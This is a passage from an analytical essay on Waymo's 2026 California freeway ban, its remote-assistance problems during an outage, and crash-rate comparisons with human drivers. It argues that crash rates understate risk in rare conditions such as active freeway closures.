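The outage supports only part of this argument. Waymo did underestimate an unusual event, but its procedure erred toward requesting help at intersections that the cars could mostly handle. The company overestimated the capacity of the people who answered those requests.

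Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026 fits Woods's argument better. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating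 areas.

During the outage, many cars stopped and waited for a response that came late. On Route 101, cars drove where they should not have. More remote staff would have helped during the outage, but they can't help a car that doesn't detect that it needs help.

Waymo's overall crash record is nevertheless much better than that of human drivers.

| Comparison with human drivers | Result |
|---|---|
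| All crashes counted by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, over about 50 million miles | 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for people (68% lower) |
| The same study, by city | 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles, 35% in San Francisco |
| Waymo's own analysis of injury crashes, over about 271 million miles | 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes |

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the institute's overall result, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the figures by city. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) covers the company's own analysis. Both analyses found fewer crashes, but the institute's is stronger evidence because it is independent.

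These records are serious evidence against Woods's argument. An operator that kept its cars off the road until they could handle every exception would have given up a large reduction in crashes. Automation improved results in the conditions that make up most of the work, as it did for the nurses who received accurate predictions.

But a crash rate is a poor measure of safety in rare conditions. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs past an active freeway closure, and that the cars crash there 100 times as often as human drivers do on an average mile. Over 50 million miles, this would add about two crashes to the 64 that the institute's rate implies, and raise the rate from 1.28 to 1.32 per million miles. The cars would still look about 67% safer than people. Crash rates also leave out harms such as delaying an ambulance.

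Waymo had already restricted freeway driving and taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May 2026, but the department noted that the cars had continued to enter construction zones. AI Frontiers warns against relying on repairs of this kind, because no set of tests covers every situation and each repair can introduce new faults. It recommends putting more effort into helping people recognize and recover from unexpected failures. For a car without a driver, those people may be a remote operator or a highway worker in its path. A construction crew needs a quick way to stop the car that doesn't depend on the car requesting help.
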